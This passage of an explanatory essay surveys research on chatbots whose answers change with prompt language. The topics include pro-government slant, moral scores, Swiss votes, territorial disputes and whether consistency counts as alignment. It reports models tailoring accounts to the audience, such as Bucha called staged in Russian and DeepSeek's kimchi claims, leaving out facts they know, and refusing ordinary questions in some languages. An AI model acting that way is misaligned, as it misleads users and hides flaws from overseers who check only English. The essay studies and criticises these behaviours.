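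If state control of the media causes the slant, the slant should also appear for other countries where the press isn't free. The sixth study covered 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Finland. This threshold excludes languages like Spanish and Arabic, whose text comes from too many countries to reflect one government's control. Waight and colleagues asked about 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the local language and in English.

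The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as the English ones or somewhat more critical. The pattern was weaker for questions about named leaders, especially in the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging them.

Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in the same languages, to check whether chatbots are more positive about everything in certain ones, as Claude is warmer in Hindi. They found that the pattern was specific to the speakers' own country. People in some of these countries might write proudly about their governments even without state control, and this is harder to rule out. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies settles the question alone, but they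 think state control best explains all of them.

The audits used models from 2023 and 2024. On the paper's companion website, Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English answers and the 37-country study on models current in 2026, so the slant extends beyond GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries.

### When the same mechanism teaches useful facts

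Governments also publish useful information in their own languages, and models can learn that too. In a side study, Waight and colleagues collected the childhood vaccine schedules of 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be when given a particular dose. The questions didn't name the country.

Every model most often gave the American schedule, which many other countries share. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to get it right when a larger share of the language's speakers lived there. GPT-4o's estimated chance of giving the local age was 8% for a country with 60% of a language's speakers and about 17% for a country with 98%.

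A parent in Japan who asks in Japanese needs the Japanese schedule, so it can help that a model learns different things from text in different languages. It helps only a little, since even at 17%, about five in six answers are wrong for that country. As with ambulance numbers, the answer should name the country it applies to.

### Does the slant come from training text or from post-training?

Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts. Since GPT-4o has also learned from Chinese state media, the developer's choices probably matter too.

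Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that most of the bias comes from post-training. They tested seven small, freely downloadable models, comparing each *base model*, which has only been through pretraining, with the finished chat model. They gave each version short stories about disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. In one story, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They also swapped the countries' roles, so a model counted as favouring China only if it sided with China both as the intruder and as the defender.

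In English, six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. Post-training changed Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the most, moving it from roughly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to 1. After post-training, all three Western models were less favourable to China, while all the Chinese models except Yi, three of the four, were more favourable.

The link to the developer's country is weaker than these results suggest. If post-training moved models in random directions, at least six out of seven would move toward their developer's country about one time in 16. Bladon and Bent's more cautious test also counts cases where at least six move away from it, which gives one in eight. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly in favour of China, and when it could explain its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, it sided with China about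 as often as with the other country.

The paper's findings are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, although its title suggests a conflict. Bladon and Bent's main result comes from comparing a model before and after post-training in one language, while Waight and colleagues compare a model's answers in two languages. A model can learn a more positive account of China from Chinese text, and post-training can then make the model more or less favourable to China in every language.

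Bladon and Bent's figures fit this explanation. All seven base models became more favourable to China when the prompt changed from English to Chinese. The results for two of them are unreliable, but the other five would all shift in the same direction by chance only one time in 16. The effect in those five was small, raising the odds in China's favour by about a fifth on average. Post-training widened the gap between the languages on average, but the increase was small enough to be chance.

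The small effect isn't strong evidence against Waight and colleagues' findings, because the stories left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. The stories also concerned disputes between countries, while Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders, institutions and political system. Waight and colleagues' Llama experiment shows that a slant from pretraining can survive post-training, since every version went through the same post-training and still gave different answers.

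But that post-training was in English and wasn't designed to correct political slant. Training on balanced answers in Chinese might remove much of the slant. Bladon and Bent also admit they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or only makes an existing one show up in a multiple-choice test.

Researchers could learn more about where the slant comes from by asking one model about Xi Jinping in Chinese and English at every stage of its training. Bladon and Bent suggest using models like OLMo, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. If the answers differed in the base model, the slant would predate post-training, but if they began to differ only later, post-training would be the more likely cause.

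### Prompt language and the developer's country

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) measured the effects of prompt language and the developer's country separately. They chose 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, such as American policy on Taiwan and China's response to Covid-19, and asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about these issues. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Lim and Röttger used a model judge, which they had checked against human ratings, to classify the replies from entirely favourable to entirely critical.

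| Entirely favourable replies (%) | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 10.2 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 10.7 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 6.1 | 11.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 4.1 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 29.5 |

All four models wrote more favourably about China in Chinese, but the share of their replies about American issues that were entirely favourable also rose. Some of the change may be a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose by 8 percentage points on American issues and 16 on Chinese ones, so general positivity could explain about half of the rise on Chinese issues. For Qwen 3, it rose by 5 points and 23 points, so general positivity could explain much less. The American issues are an imperfect comparison, though,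 because some also concern China, such as its use of giant pandas in diplomacy.

In Lim and Röttger's tests, only the Chinese models were more critical of the United States overall when prompted in Chinese. Their conclusion that Chinese prompts favour China and disfavour the United States is therefore too broad on the second point. On American issues, the share of DeepSeek's replies that were mostly or entirely critical rose from 19% in English to 30% in Chinese, and Qwen's rose by about as much. The two American models were slightly less critical of the United States in Chinese, although they may have been harsher on particular issues.

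Lim and Röttger compared the effects of prompt language and developer's country by measuring how much each changed the mix of favourable, neutral and critical replies. On a scale where 0 means no change, switching the prompt language scored 0.066 on average and switching the developer's country scored 0.056. Language tended to matter more on Chinese issues, and the developer's country on American ones. Changing the language shifts the answers of models from both countries, and models from the two countries differ even in the same language, so neither effect fully accounts for the other.

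Translation may account for some of the language effect, because a model that responds to the connotations of a translated phrase is partly answering a different question. Three of the models showed one of their largest differences on "Chinese foreign influence campaigns". In English, "influence campaign" suggests covert manipulation, while the literal Chinese translation sounds less sinister. Similarly, Lim and Röttger translated "Xi Jinping's approach to governance" with *zhiguo zhi dao*, a rather dignified phrase for the art of governing a country.

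Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight American, Chinese and French models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the leader can get things done. The models gave authoritarian leaders low ratings in English and significantly higher ones in Mandarin. Similarly, the models Waight and colleagues tested portrayed Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese.

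Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the models to rate their agreement with 30 statements from a psychological test for authoritarian attitudes. Most models disagreed overall in both languages, but less strongly in Mandarin. On a scale from 1 to 6, for example, Llama 4 Maverick's agreement that an insult to "our honor" should always be punished rose from 1.3 in English to 3 in Mandarin.

A change of language can also lead a model to favour a country other than China. Bladon and Bent found that the French model Mistral sided against France by about 4 to 1 in English but favoured it by about 3 to 2 in French. The English figure is less reliable because Mistral was unlikely to give either of the two permitted answers. Mistral was also the only French model tested, so the result doesn't show how French models behave in general.

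### Why English isn't a neutral baseline

Most of these comparisons measure how much more favourable an answer is than the English one, but the English answer may itself be slanted. English-language newspapers have their own national interests and blind spots, and Lim and Röttger found that answers to English prompts tended to favour the United States and disfavour China. In Bladon and Bent's test, the Western chat models' English answers went against China.

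We can't tell from a gap between answers in two languages which one is closer to the truth. Suppose we could score answers about China from −10 (unfairly hostile) to +10 (unfairly flattering), with 0 being fair. If the Chinese answer scores 4 points higher than the English one, the English could be at 0 and the Chinese at +4, or they could be at −4 and 0, or at −2 and +2. Training the Chinese answers to match the English ones would be right in the first case, harmful in the second, and in the third would only replace one bias with the opposite one.

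Waight and colleagues repeated their 37-country study on a sample of the questions, using Spanish and then Chinese as the baseline instead of English. The link with press freedom remained, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the baseline. This makes it unlikely that a peculiarity of English produced the result, but it doesn't show whether Spanish is neutral or how fair any of the answers were.

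To judge whether an answer is accurate, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from a chatbot's answer in any language. De la Fuente and colleagues used the official election rules and found that 29% of the English answers also failed to meet that standard. Similarly, investigators' evidence about the killings in Bucha shows that Alice's Russian answer is false, regardless of how Alice responds in English.

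A fair selection of facts is harder to define, but historians who read both Chinese and English sources could list what a short account of Mao's rule should include, such as the famine and the rise in life expectancy. If a model left out the famine in Chinese and the rise in life expectancy in English, its replies in both languages would need correcting.

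## Moral judgements, policy opinions and territorial disputes

Chatbots' answers also change with the language on moral and policy questions, such as whether parents are wrong to read a teenager's private messages or whether Switzerland should raise its pensions. Researchers can't check these answers against evidence in the same way as claims about an election deadline or a massacre. Whether the changes show respect for local values depends partly on what the user asked for.

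### Reporting, advising and judging

Suppose the engineer from Madrid asks a chatbot three questions about parents reading their children's private messages. She wants a *report* when she asks, "What do most parents in Spain think about it?" She wants *advice* that fits her own values when she says, "I promised my daughter I'd never spy on her, and I take promises seriously. What should I do?" She wants a *verdict* when she asks, "Was my sister wrong to read her son's messages?"

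A report of people's opinions may vary with the place and time it describes. Parents in Spain and Japan may think differently, but a survey of parents in Spain has the same result in every language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country brings the answers of four models, including GPT-5.4, closer to what people there told the World Values Survey, a large international study of moral and political attitudes. The test uses Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. Where the three Arab countries disagree, a model that reported a single "Arabic" opinion would be wrong about at least one of them.

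Advice may vary with the values of the person asking. A Muslim couple who avoid paying interest need different advice about buying a flat than a couple who don't mind a mortgage. If the Muslim husband asks in Turkish and his wife asks in German, and both say they avoid interest, they should get the same advice. The chatbot can help them without sharing their values, and it should tell both couples the same thing about what a loan costs.

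Whether it is wrong for parents to read their son's messages may depend on the facts of the case, such as his age or whether they had reason to fear for his safety. Custom can also matter. If a family shares one phone, the son doesn't expect privacy, so reading his messages betrays less trust. The same act can therefore be wrong in one family and fine in another, even if moral truth doesn't depend on culture. But the family's custom doesn't change when the boy's aunt switches from Spanish to English.

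A chatbot can also withhold its verdict and set out the main arguments. That is reasonable on a contested question, as long as it does the same in every language.

### Scoring moral topics from 0 to 100

In March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* reported a test of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored sensitive topics in four languages, from 0 to 100, by "how important and positive they are for society". Each result averages 20 answers from one model about one topic in one language.

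In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Because the scores shifted in both directions, a tendency to give higher or lower numbers in Arabic can't explain them. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were fairly stable across languages.

Two results don't fit the idea that each language brings out its speakers' values. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored homosexuality relatively high in Chinese, although acceptance in China is low by Western European standards. Sonnet 4.6 scored almost every topic between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

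The scores of the two larger models varied more between languages. Their average standard deviation was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. Differences this large between the four models would arise by chance about one time in eight.

The question's ambiguity is a weakness. A topic can be important without being positive, and "society" could mean any society. A model that takes the Arabic prompt to be about Arab societies may describe attitudes there when the question was meant to elicit the model's own judgement. Asking the question 20 times averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct for a bad translation. For example, Arabic has both a neutral and a pejorative term for homosexuality, and using the pejorative one could lower all 20 scores. Testing several wordings in each language would show how much the wording affects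 the scores.

### Swiss votes in four languages

Swiss referendums make a cleaner test, because the government publishes an official booklet on each vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine models the official summaries of 48 national votes held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. The country and the proposal were the same in every language, so a difference in locale can't justify a different vote.

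| Model | Same vote in every language (%) | Expected from random votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8 | 13 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3 | 20 |
| Mistral Large | 50.0 | 23 |

The last column, calculated from Barmettler's figures, shows how often a model's votes would match across languages if it voted at random but kept its actual share of yes votes in each language. Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals in German and on most of them in the other languages, so its votes would usually match even if it ignored their content. GPT-5.4 voted yes about half the time, which makes its score much more impressive.

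GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 votes. Its German answers also matched the real result on 47 of the 48, so its answers may partly reflect Swiss voting results in its training data. Those results would be the same in every language, so GPT-5.4 might be less consistent on a proposal that nobody has voted on yet.

Refusals can make a model look more consistent than it is. If a model votes no in German, French and Italian but refuses to answer in Romansh, Barmettler drops the refusal and counts the three remaining answers as consistent. Mistral refused about 20 of the 48 questions in Romansh. It voted yes on about 23 of the others and no on about five, but in German it voted yes on only eight of the 48. Its votes could therefore match in all four languages on at most 13 questions, eight with yes and five with no. Counting a refusal as a different answer would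 lower Mistral's consistency from 50% to 27% or less.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in German but only 54% in Romansh, and Barmettler left it out of the comparison. Whether Gemini answers at all may matter more to its users than whether its few answers agree. A fair comparison needs to report both how often a model answers in each language and how often its answers match.

### Does drift represent local values?

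French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland often vote differently, for example on welfare and relations with the European Union. If models gave French speakers the views of French-speaking Switzerland, the models' French and German answers should differ most on the votes that divided the two regions. Barmettler found no such pattern. The correlation was −0.23, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and this could easily be due to chance. With only 48 votes, the test would miss a modest relationship of 0.3 almost half the time, so the result is mainly evidence against a strong one.

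Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, made a similar comparison across many countries. They used 13 questions, taken from two international surveys, about whether acts such as divorce, tax cheating or political violence are ever justifiable. They asked GPT-4o-mini, an older model, each question ten times in each language the surveys had used, and compared its answers with those of people in each country.

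The model's answers varied with the language, but not in the way that people's answers vary between countries. They were closest to public opinion in rich Western democracies. On divorce, abortion and homosexuality, answers in all languages clustered around the range typical of those countries. The model condemned bribery and tax cheating more strongly than people do almost everywhere. Its answers on political violence differed more between languages than people's answers do between countries.

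Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about how the model's answers on topics such as abortion differ from public opinion outside the West. They call the answers more restrictive, but also say that the answers move towards the more accepting Western range. Either way, the model failed to represent local opinion.

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the best evidence that drift can follow local opinion. Chupilkin had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. Across 35 countries, the balance in the local languages correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who viewed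 Russia favourably.

That relationship is real, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in opinion between countries. The models' answers also favoured Ukraine in every language, with a balance of −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. A Russian who supports the war would therefore still get answers he mostly disagrees with.

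Some of the pattern may come from poor language skills. Suppose a model's balance would be −60 in any language it understood perfectly, but it misreads a third of the statements in Sango and rates those at random. Its balance in Sango would be −40, which would look like greater sympathy for Russia. Poor language skills can't easily explain why the balance was less negative in Mandarin (−43) than in Swedish (−54), because models have far more Chinese text to learn from.

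In these studies, drift sometimes follows local opinion and sometimes doesn't, so a difference between two answers isn't evidence that either one represents the views of people who speak that language. Anyone who defends the difference as local values has to show that it matches the actual difference in opinion in direction and approximate size.

### The relativist defence

Even a perfect match with local opinion wouldn't show that a model should change its verdict. A defender of the variation could argue for that as follows:

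1. Whether an act is right or wrong depends on the norms of a culture.
2. The language of a prompt indicates the culture of the person asking.
3. A model's moral verdicts should therefore follow the language.

*Moral relativism* is the claim that moral truth depends on culture. Surveys show that cultures disagree about divorce, but disagreement alone doesn't make everyone right, just as it didn't when people disagreed about whether the Earth moves. Relativists reply that astronomers found evidence that settled that question, while moral disagreements persist even among people who agree on the facts. They think the best explanation is that there is no moral truth beyond each culture's norms. Critics object that relativism would make anyone who opposed slavery in a society that accepted it mistaken by definition.

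Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, but even if the relativists are right, we still need to know whose culture counts. Some relativists apply the norms of the person who acts, and others apply the norms of the person who judges. If the norms of the person acting count, the verdict on the engineer's sister depends on the sister's culture, whoever asks about her. If the engineer's norms count, they are the same whether she asks in Spanish on Monday or in English on Tuesday. Her two opposite verdicts would make sense only if the norms belonged to the language itself, so that breaking the same promise could be wrong when described in Spanish and fine when described in English.

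Language is also a weak indicator of culture. In the surveys that Vicario and colleagues used, 86% of interviews in Kenya and 81% in Singapore were in English, and 46% in Ukraine were in Russian. A model that inferred British or Russian values from these languages would be wrong about most of these people. People within one culture also disagree about issues like divorce.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. Suppose divorce is wrong by the norms of one culture and acceptable by those of another. The statement "Divorce is wrong by the first culture's norms and acceptable by the second's" is then true in every language. A relativist should want the chatbot to say whose norms it is applying, because a plain "yes" in one language and "no" in another leaves out the norms that, according to relativism, make each answer true.

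The argument reflects a reasonable worry that if a model gives the same verdict in every language, that verdict may simply be the one most common in the West, as GPT-4o-mini's answers on divorce and abortion suggest. A chatbot can respond by giving fewer verdicts and describing more of the disagreement. Giving opposite verdicts in different languages doesn't help, because speakers of each language don't learn that the other view exists.

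### Bilingual people shift too

Another defence is that people's moral judgements also change with language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked students whether they would push a heavy man off a footbridge, killing him, to stop a runaway train that would otherwise kill five people. In their larger experiment, 18% of participants who read the question in their native language chose to push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign one.

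| Would push the man (%) | Asked in Spanish | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers | 19 | 47 |
| Native English speakers | 40 | 18 |

Each group was more willing to push the man when reading in its foreign language. If Spanish brought out Spanish values, both groups should have moved in the same direction when they read Spanish, so the result doesn't support the idea that a language carries its culture's morals. Language had no effect in a less emotional version, where the participant saves the five by switching the train to a track where it kills one person. About 80% chose to switch it in either language.

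Later research found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants. In dilemmas like the footbridge, people using a foreign language were on average 0.32 standard deviations more willing to sacrifice one person for many. If judgements follow a bell curve, a random person using a foreign language would be more willing to do so than a random person using a native one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if language had no effect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that found an even smaller effect.

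Fluency seems to matter. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found that people who knew the foreign language better were less likely to choose the sacrifice. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect of language in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens people's emotional reactions and leaves more room for weighing costs and benefits. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian found that a foreign language weakened emotions in both versions of the dilemma but changed only judgements about the footbridge. They suggest that people have less access to moral and social norms in a foreign language. A foreign language might improve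 people's judgement if Costa and colleagues are right, or impair it if Geipel and colleagues are, but neither explanation implies that a person's two different answers are both right.

The effect explains why people's judgements change, but it doesn't justify the change. People make more arithmetic mistakes when they are tired, but a calculator shouldn't imitate that. Costa and colleagues themselves think the answer shouldn't depend on the language, provided the person understands the question. Someone who notices that they gave two different answers can reconsider, but a chatbot user normally sees only one answer and has no reason to ask the chatbot to reconsider.

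### Who controls a territory, who claims it and what to call it

Two islets lie between South Korea and Japan. South Korea controls them and calls them Dokdo, while Japan claims them and calls them Takeshima. In English, they are also known as the Liancourt Rocks.

A chatbot can reasonably say "Dokdo" in Korean and "Takeshima" in Japanese, because names are conventions of a language. Apple Maps does this too, according to Asia Business Daily's *'13 Reasons Why Dokdo Is Japanese Territory'... Apple Siri Faces Controversy Again*. In both languages, the chatbot should also say that South Korea controls the islets and Japan claims them. Giving the other name as well helps readers look up the other side's case.

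The name used for a disputed territory can also influence the answer. In a demonstration by the AI company Opper, several models had to name one country for "Takeshima", and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its vote to Japan because the name is Japanese. When another question called the islands the "Liancourt Rocks" and asked who rightfully owned them, Gemini answered that South Korea controls them and that Japan's claim is unresolved. That answer would also have worked for the question about Takeshima.

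Some people object even to calling the islets disputed. Asia Business Daily's *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"* reports that Seo Kyung-deok, a South Korean professor, complained to OpenAI that ChatGPT called them disputed territory in Korean, English and Japanese. South Korea's government also says there is no dispute. A chatbot can report this position without adopting it by saying, "Japan claims the islets. South Korea rejects the claim and says there is no territorial dispute."

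In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) present BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories, written in the languages of the countries that claim them. Each question has the form "Is Ceuta a territory of Spain or Morocco?" They argue that territorial claims differ from customs because people can accept that another culture celebrates weddings differently, but can't accept two claims to sole ownership of the same land.

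In a study of territorial disputes, GPT-4 named the country that controls a territory 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language, but only 63.2% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. Dividing the gap between these figures by the lower one gives the study's measure of bias, about 22%. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper reduced the bias to 10%, while telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country raised it to 34%. However, the peacekeeper prompt also reduced agreement between languages from 66% to 56% for territories that no single country clearly controls.

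When asked which country Crimea is a territory of, GPT-4, now an old model, chose Russia in Russian and Ukraine in Ukrainian. Such questions remain a problem for newer models because "a territory of" can mean either control or legal ownership. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, while most countries recognise it as part of Ukraine. A model can avoid the ambiguity by saying who controls the place, who claims it and whose claim other countries recognise, since these facts don't depend on the language.

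Searching for sources helps only if the model finds both sides. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used BorderLines to test models that first looked up articles from state media. Articles that governments had aimed at foreign readers made the answers differ more between languages. The differences were smaller when the search covered the wider topic and mixed competing claims. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) made GPT-4o's answers more consistent by having it weigh the arguments in the documents it found.

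Models don't always favour a claimant when prompted in its language. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested five models on four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. Of a small Korean model's 16 answers about Dokdo, 12 favoured Korea and one favoured Japan. An old version of the Chinese model Qwen favoured Korea in three of its four answers in Japanese and never favoured Japan. They conclude that a model's country of origin can matter more than the prompt language in such disputes. However, four questions per language are too few to measure either effect well.

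A test's pass criteria can also favour one side of a dispute. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, gave 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Taiwan does have its own elected government, but China disputes its sovereignty. An answer could also fail for containing phrases such as "province of China", even though an accurate description of China's claim might include them.

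Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models answered differently in the two languages. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages, Qwen3 Max failed every question in both, and Llama 3.3 got the same nine questions right in each. So at most 13 models differed between the languages.

### Kimchi, festivals and inventions

Disputes about where a food or festival comes from raise similar problems. In February 2025, South Korea's intelligence service said that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave different answers in different languages. According to The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese* (2025), DeepSeek called kimchi a signature Korean food when answering in Korean, but said in Chinese that its origin was "not Korea, but China". It described the Dano festival as Korean when answering in Korean, and as Chinese when answering in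 Chinese or English. ChatGPT and the Korean model CLOVA X gave the same answers in every language.

Translation might explain part of the difference. The Chinese word *paocai* covers various pickled vegetables, including a Sichuan dish that is not kimchi, and many Chinese speakers use it for kimchi too. A question about the origin of *paocai* may therefore be about a different dish. OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026) records that Google Translate caused an outcry in South Korea in April 2026 by translating "kimchi" as *paocai* and "Dokdo" as "Takeshima". A good answer in either language would describe both dishes and make clear which one it refers to.

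Translation is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's answers about the Northeast Project, a Chinese research programme that treats the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo as part of Chinese history. Koreans consider the kingdom Korean. In Korean, DeepSeek said that neighbouring countries had various perspectives on the project. In Chinese and English, it called the project legitimate and in China's national interest. Only users who asked in Korean learned that there was a disagreement. The news report doesn't say how often the agency asked each question, and DeepSeek has since released newer models.

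In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a milder version of the problem on a larger scale. They asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims, and collected about 76,000 answers. When the question was in Russian, 85% of the answers about radio mentioned the Russian physicist Alexander Popov, compared with 48% in the other languages. Nearly all the answers about radio in every language mentioned the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi.

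Across all the disputes, asking in the language of an inventor's country raised the odds of a mention by 80%. An inventor who otherwise appears in 50% of answers would then appear in 64%. The effect was strongest for less famous inventors, while people such as Alexander Graham Bell appeared almost everywhere.

An answer can mention Popov without crediting him with the invention, and more than 95% of the answers acknowledged a rival or a dispute. "Who invented the radio?" also has more than one reasonable answer. Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895, and Marconi applied for a patent on a wireless telegraph in 1896. A chatbot can give both facts in any language.

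Naming two inventors in the question made answers much less likely to present one as the undisputed inventor and ignore the rest. The rate fell from 11.2% for questions like "Who invented the radio?" to 3.1% for questions like "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?", which people can't ask if they have never heard of Popov.

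## Whether consistency across languages is part of alignment

An AI system is *aligned* if it acts on the values that people meant it to have. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably never meant their chatbots to write more favourably about the Chinese government in Chinese, or to correct people less in Hindi. If these differences count as misalignment, developers should look for them before releasing a model, as they look for deception. If they are only uneven quality, developers have to weigh them against other quality problems, such as slow replies and awkward Finnish.

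### What has to stay the same

The property in dispute is this: *with the asker's locale, identity and wishes held fixed, a change of prompt language leaves the substance of the answer unchanged.*

Replies vary from run to run, so a precise version needs probabilities. Let *s* be the substance of a reply, *q* the question, *c* the person's circumstances (locale, identity and wishes) and *L* the prompt language. For any two languages,

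P(s | q, c, L₁) = P(s | q, c, L₂)

If a model warns the engineer from Madrid about her café's cash in 90% of its Spanish replies, it should warn her in about 90% of its English ones.

A much cruder demand is that everyone should get the same answer, whatever their circumstances. An AI that met it would give people in Madrid and Chicago the same emergency number, and workers in Munich and Vienna the same deadline for going to court. People who object to consistency often have this demand in mind. The survey of medical professionals made the two demands easy to confuse, because its option for ignoring language also excluded local guidelines.

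Often the model doesn't know the person's circumstances and has to weigh the possibilities, as in the formula from Miao and colleagues:

P(s | q, L) = Σ P(s | q, c) × P(c | L)

The language appears only in the last factor. It can legitimately change the substance of an answer only by changing the model's estimate of who is asking, as with the ambulance numbers. The date the Berlin Wall fell is the same for every *c*, so that answer does not depend on the language.

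### From intended values to consistency

The main argument for counting consistency across languages as part of alignment is that developers want a model to be candid with all its users, not only those who write in English. A model that is candid in English but evasive in Hindi has learned something narrower than candour, and nobody may notice if the developer mostly checks English replies.

Anthropic's stated aims support the first step. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they want Claude to behave in safe and beneficial ways "across all circumstances", which presumably include a conversation in Hindi. Anthropic later measured Claude's values in different languages and wrote that they vary in ways it "didn't deliberately choose". An accidental difference can still be good, but it isn't a sign that the training worked as planned.

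This step fails if a developer wants the difference. Yandex's Russian chatbot Alice answered in Russian that the massacre in Bucha was staged. If Yandex wanted that answer, Alice behaved as intended, and an objection to it has to rest on honesty or fairness rather than on a definition of alignment based only on the developer's intentions.

If an AI holds a value in only one language, its training never reliably instilled that value. Similarly, a nurse who washes her hands on one ward but not on the next doesn't have a habit of handwashing, though she may have a habit of washing her hands where the head nurse can see her.

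The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can't cover every situation, and that a model can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Suppose a model learned to criticise business plans from English examples. It may have learned to look after the user's interests or to write like an English-speaking consultant. Both would produce the same replies in English, so no English test can tell them apart, but a test in Hindi might.

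Askell and colleagues give another reason to worry about a value that a model holds in only some languages. They believe that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of itself. If it learned always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the user. By the same reasoning, a model that learns to fit its account of a war to the audience might start doing the same with other claims. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by training a small model to vary its account of a war by audience and checking whether it varies other claims too.

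### Is it only a lack of skill?

Some people would attribute all of these inconsistencies between languages to capability rather than alignment. On this view, a model does worse in Swahili because it was trained on less Swahili text, which doesn't mean its values are flawed.

That is a fair description of many knowledge gaps, but it doesn't fit a model that has the fact and leaves it out. Chatbots usually mentioned Utah's signature check for mail ballots when asked about that rule, so they had the information, but they usually left it out otherwise.

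More capable models aren't reliably more consistent across languages. In the *Nature* study of state media, when answering in Chinese, the larger model from each company favoured the Chinese government more often than the smaller one did. If a lack of skill fully explained the inconsistency, we would expect the opposite.

A model that has less knowledge in one language can still be honest about the gap. Suppose a model can state 95 of 100 election rules correctly in English but only 60 in Spanish. If it tells a Spanish-speaking voter that it isn't sure about the other 40 and refers her to the election office, it is a less capable assistant in Spanish. If it makes up those 40 rules and states them confidently, it is also a less honest one.

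Knowing what you don't know is partly a skill too, so the distinction between capability and alignment is blurry. Without relying on that distinction, Askell and colleagues trace most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. The distinction is most useful for choosing a remedy. Training on more Spanish text might teach a model rules it doesn't know, but it may not teach the model to mention a rule it already knows.

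### What English tests can vouch for

Askell and colleagues want humans to be able to find and correct a model's flaws before they spread, because training is still far from perfect and any version of Claude could have harmful values. People who read only English replies can't find a flaw that appears only in Swahili.

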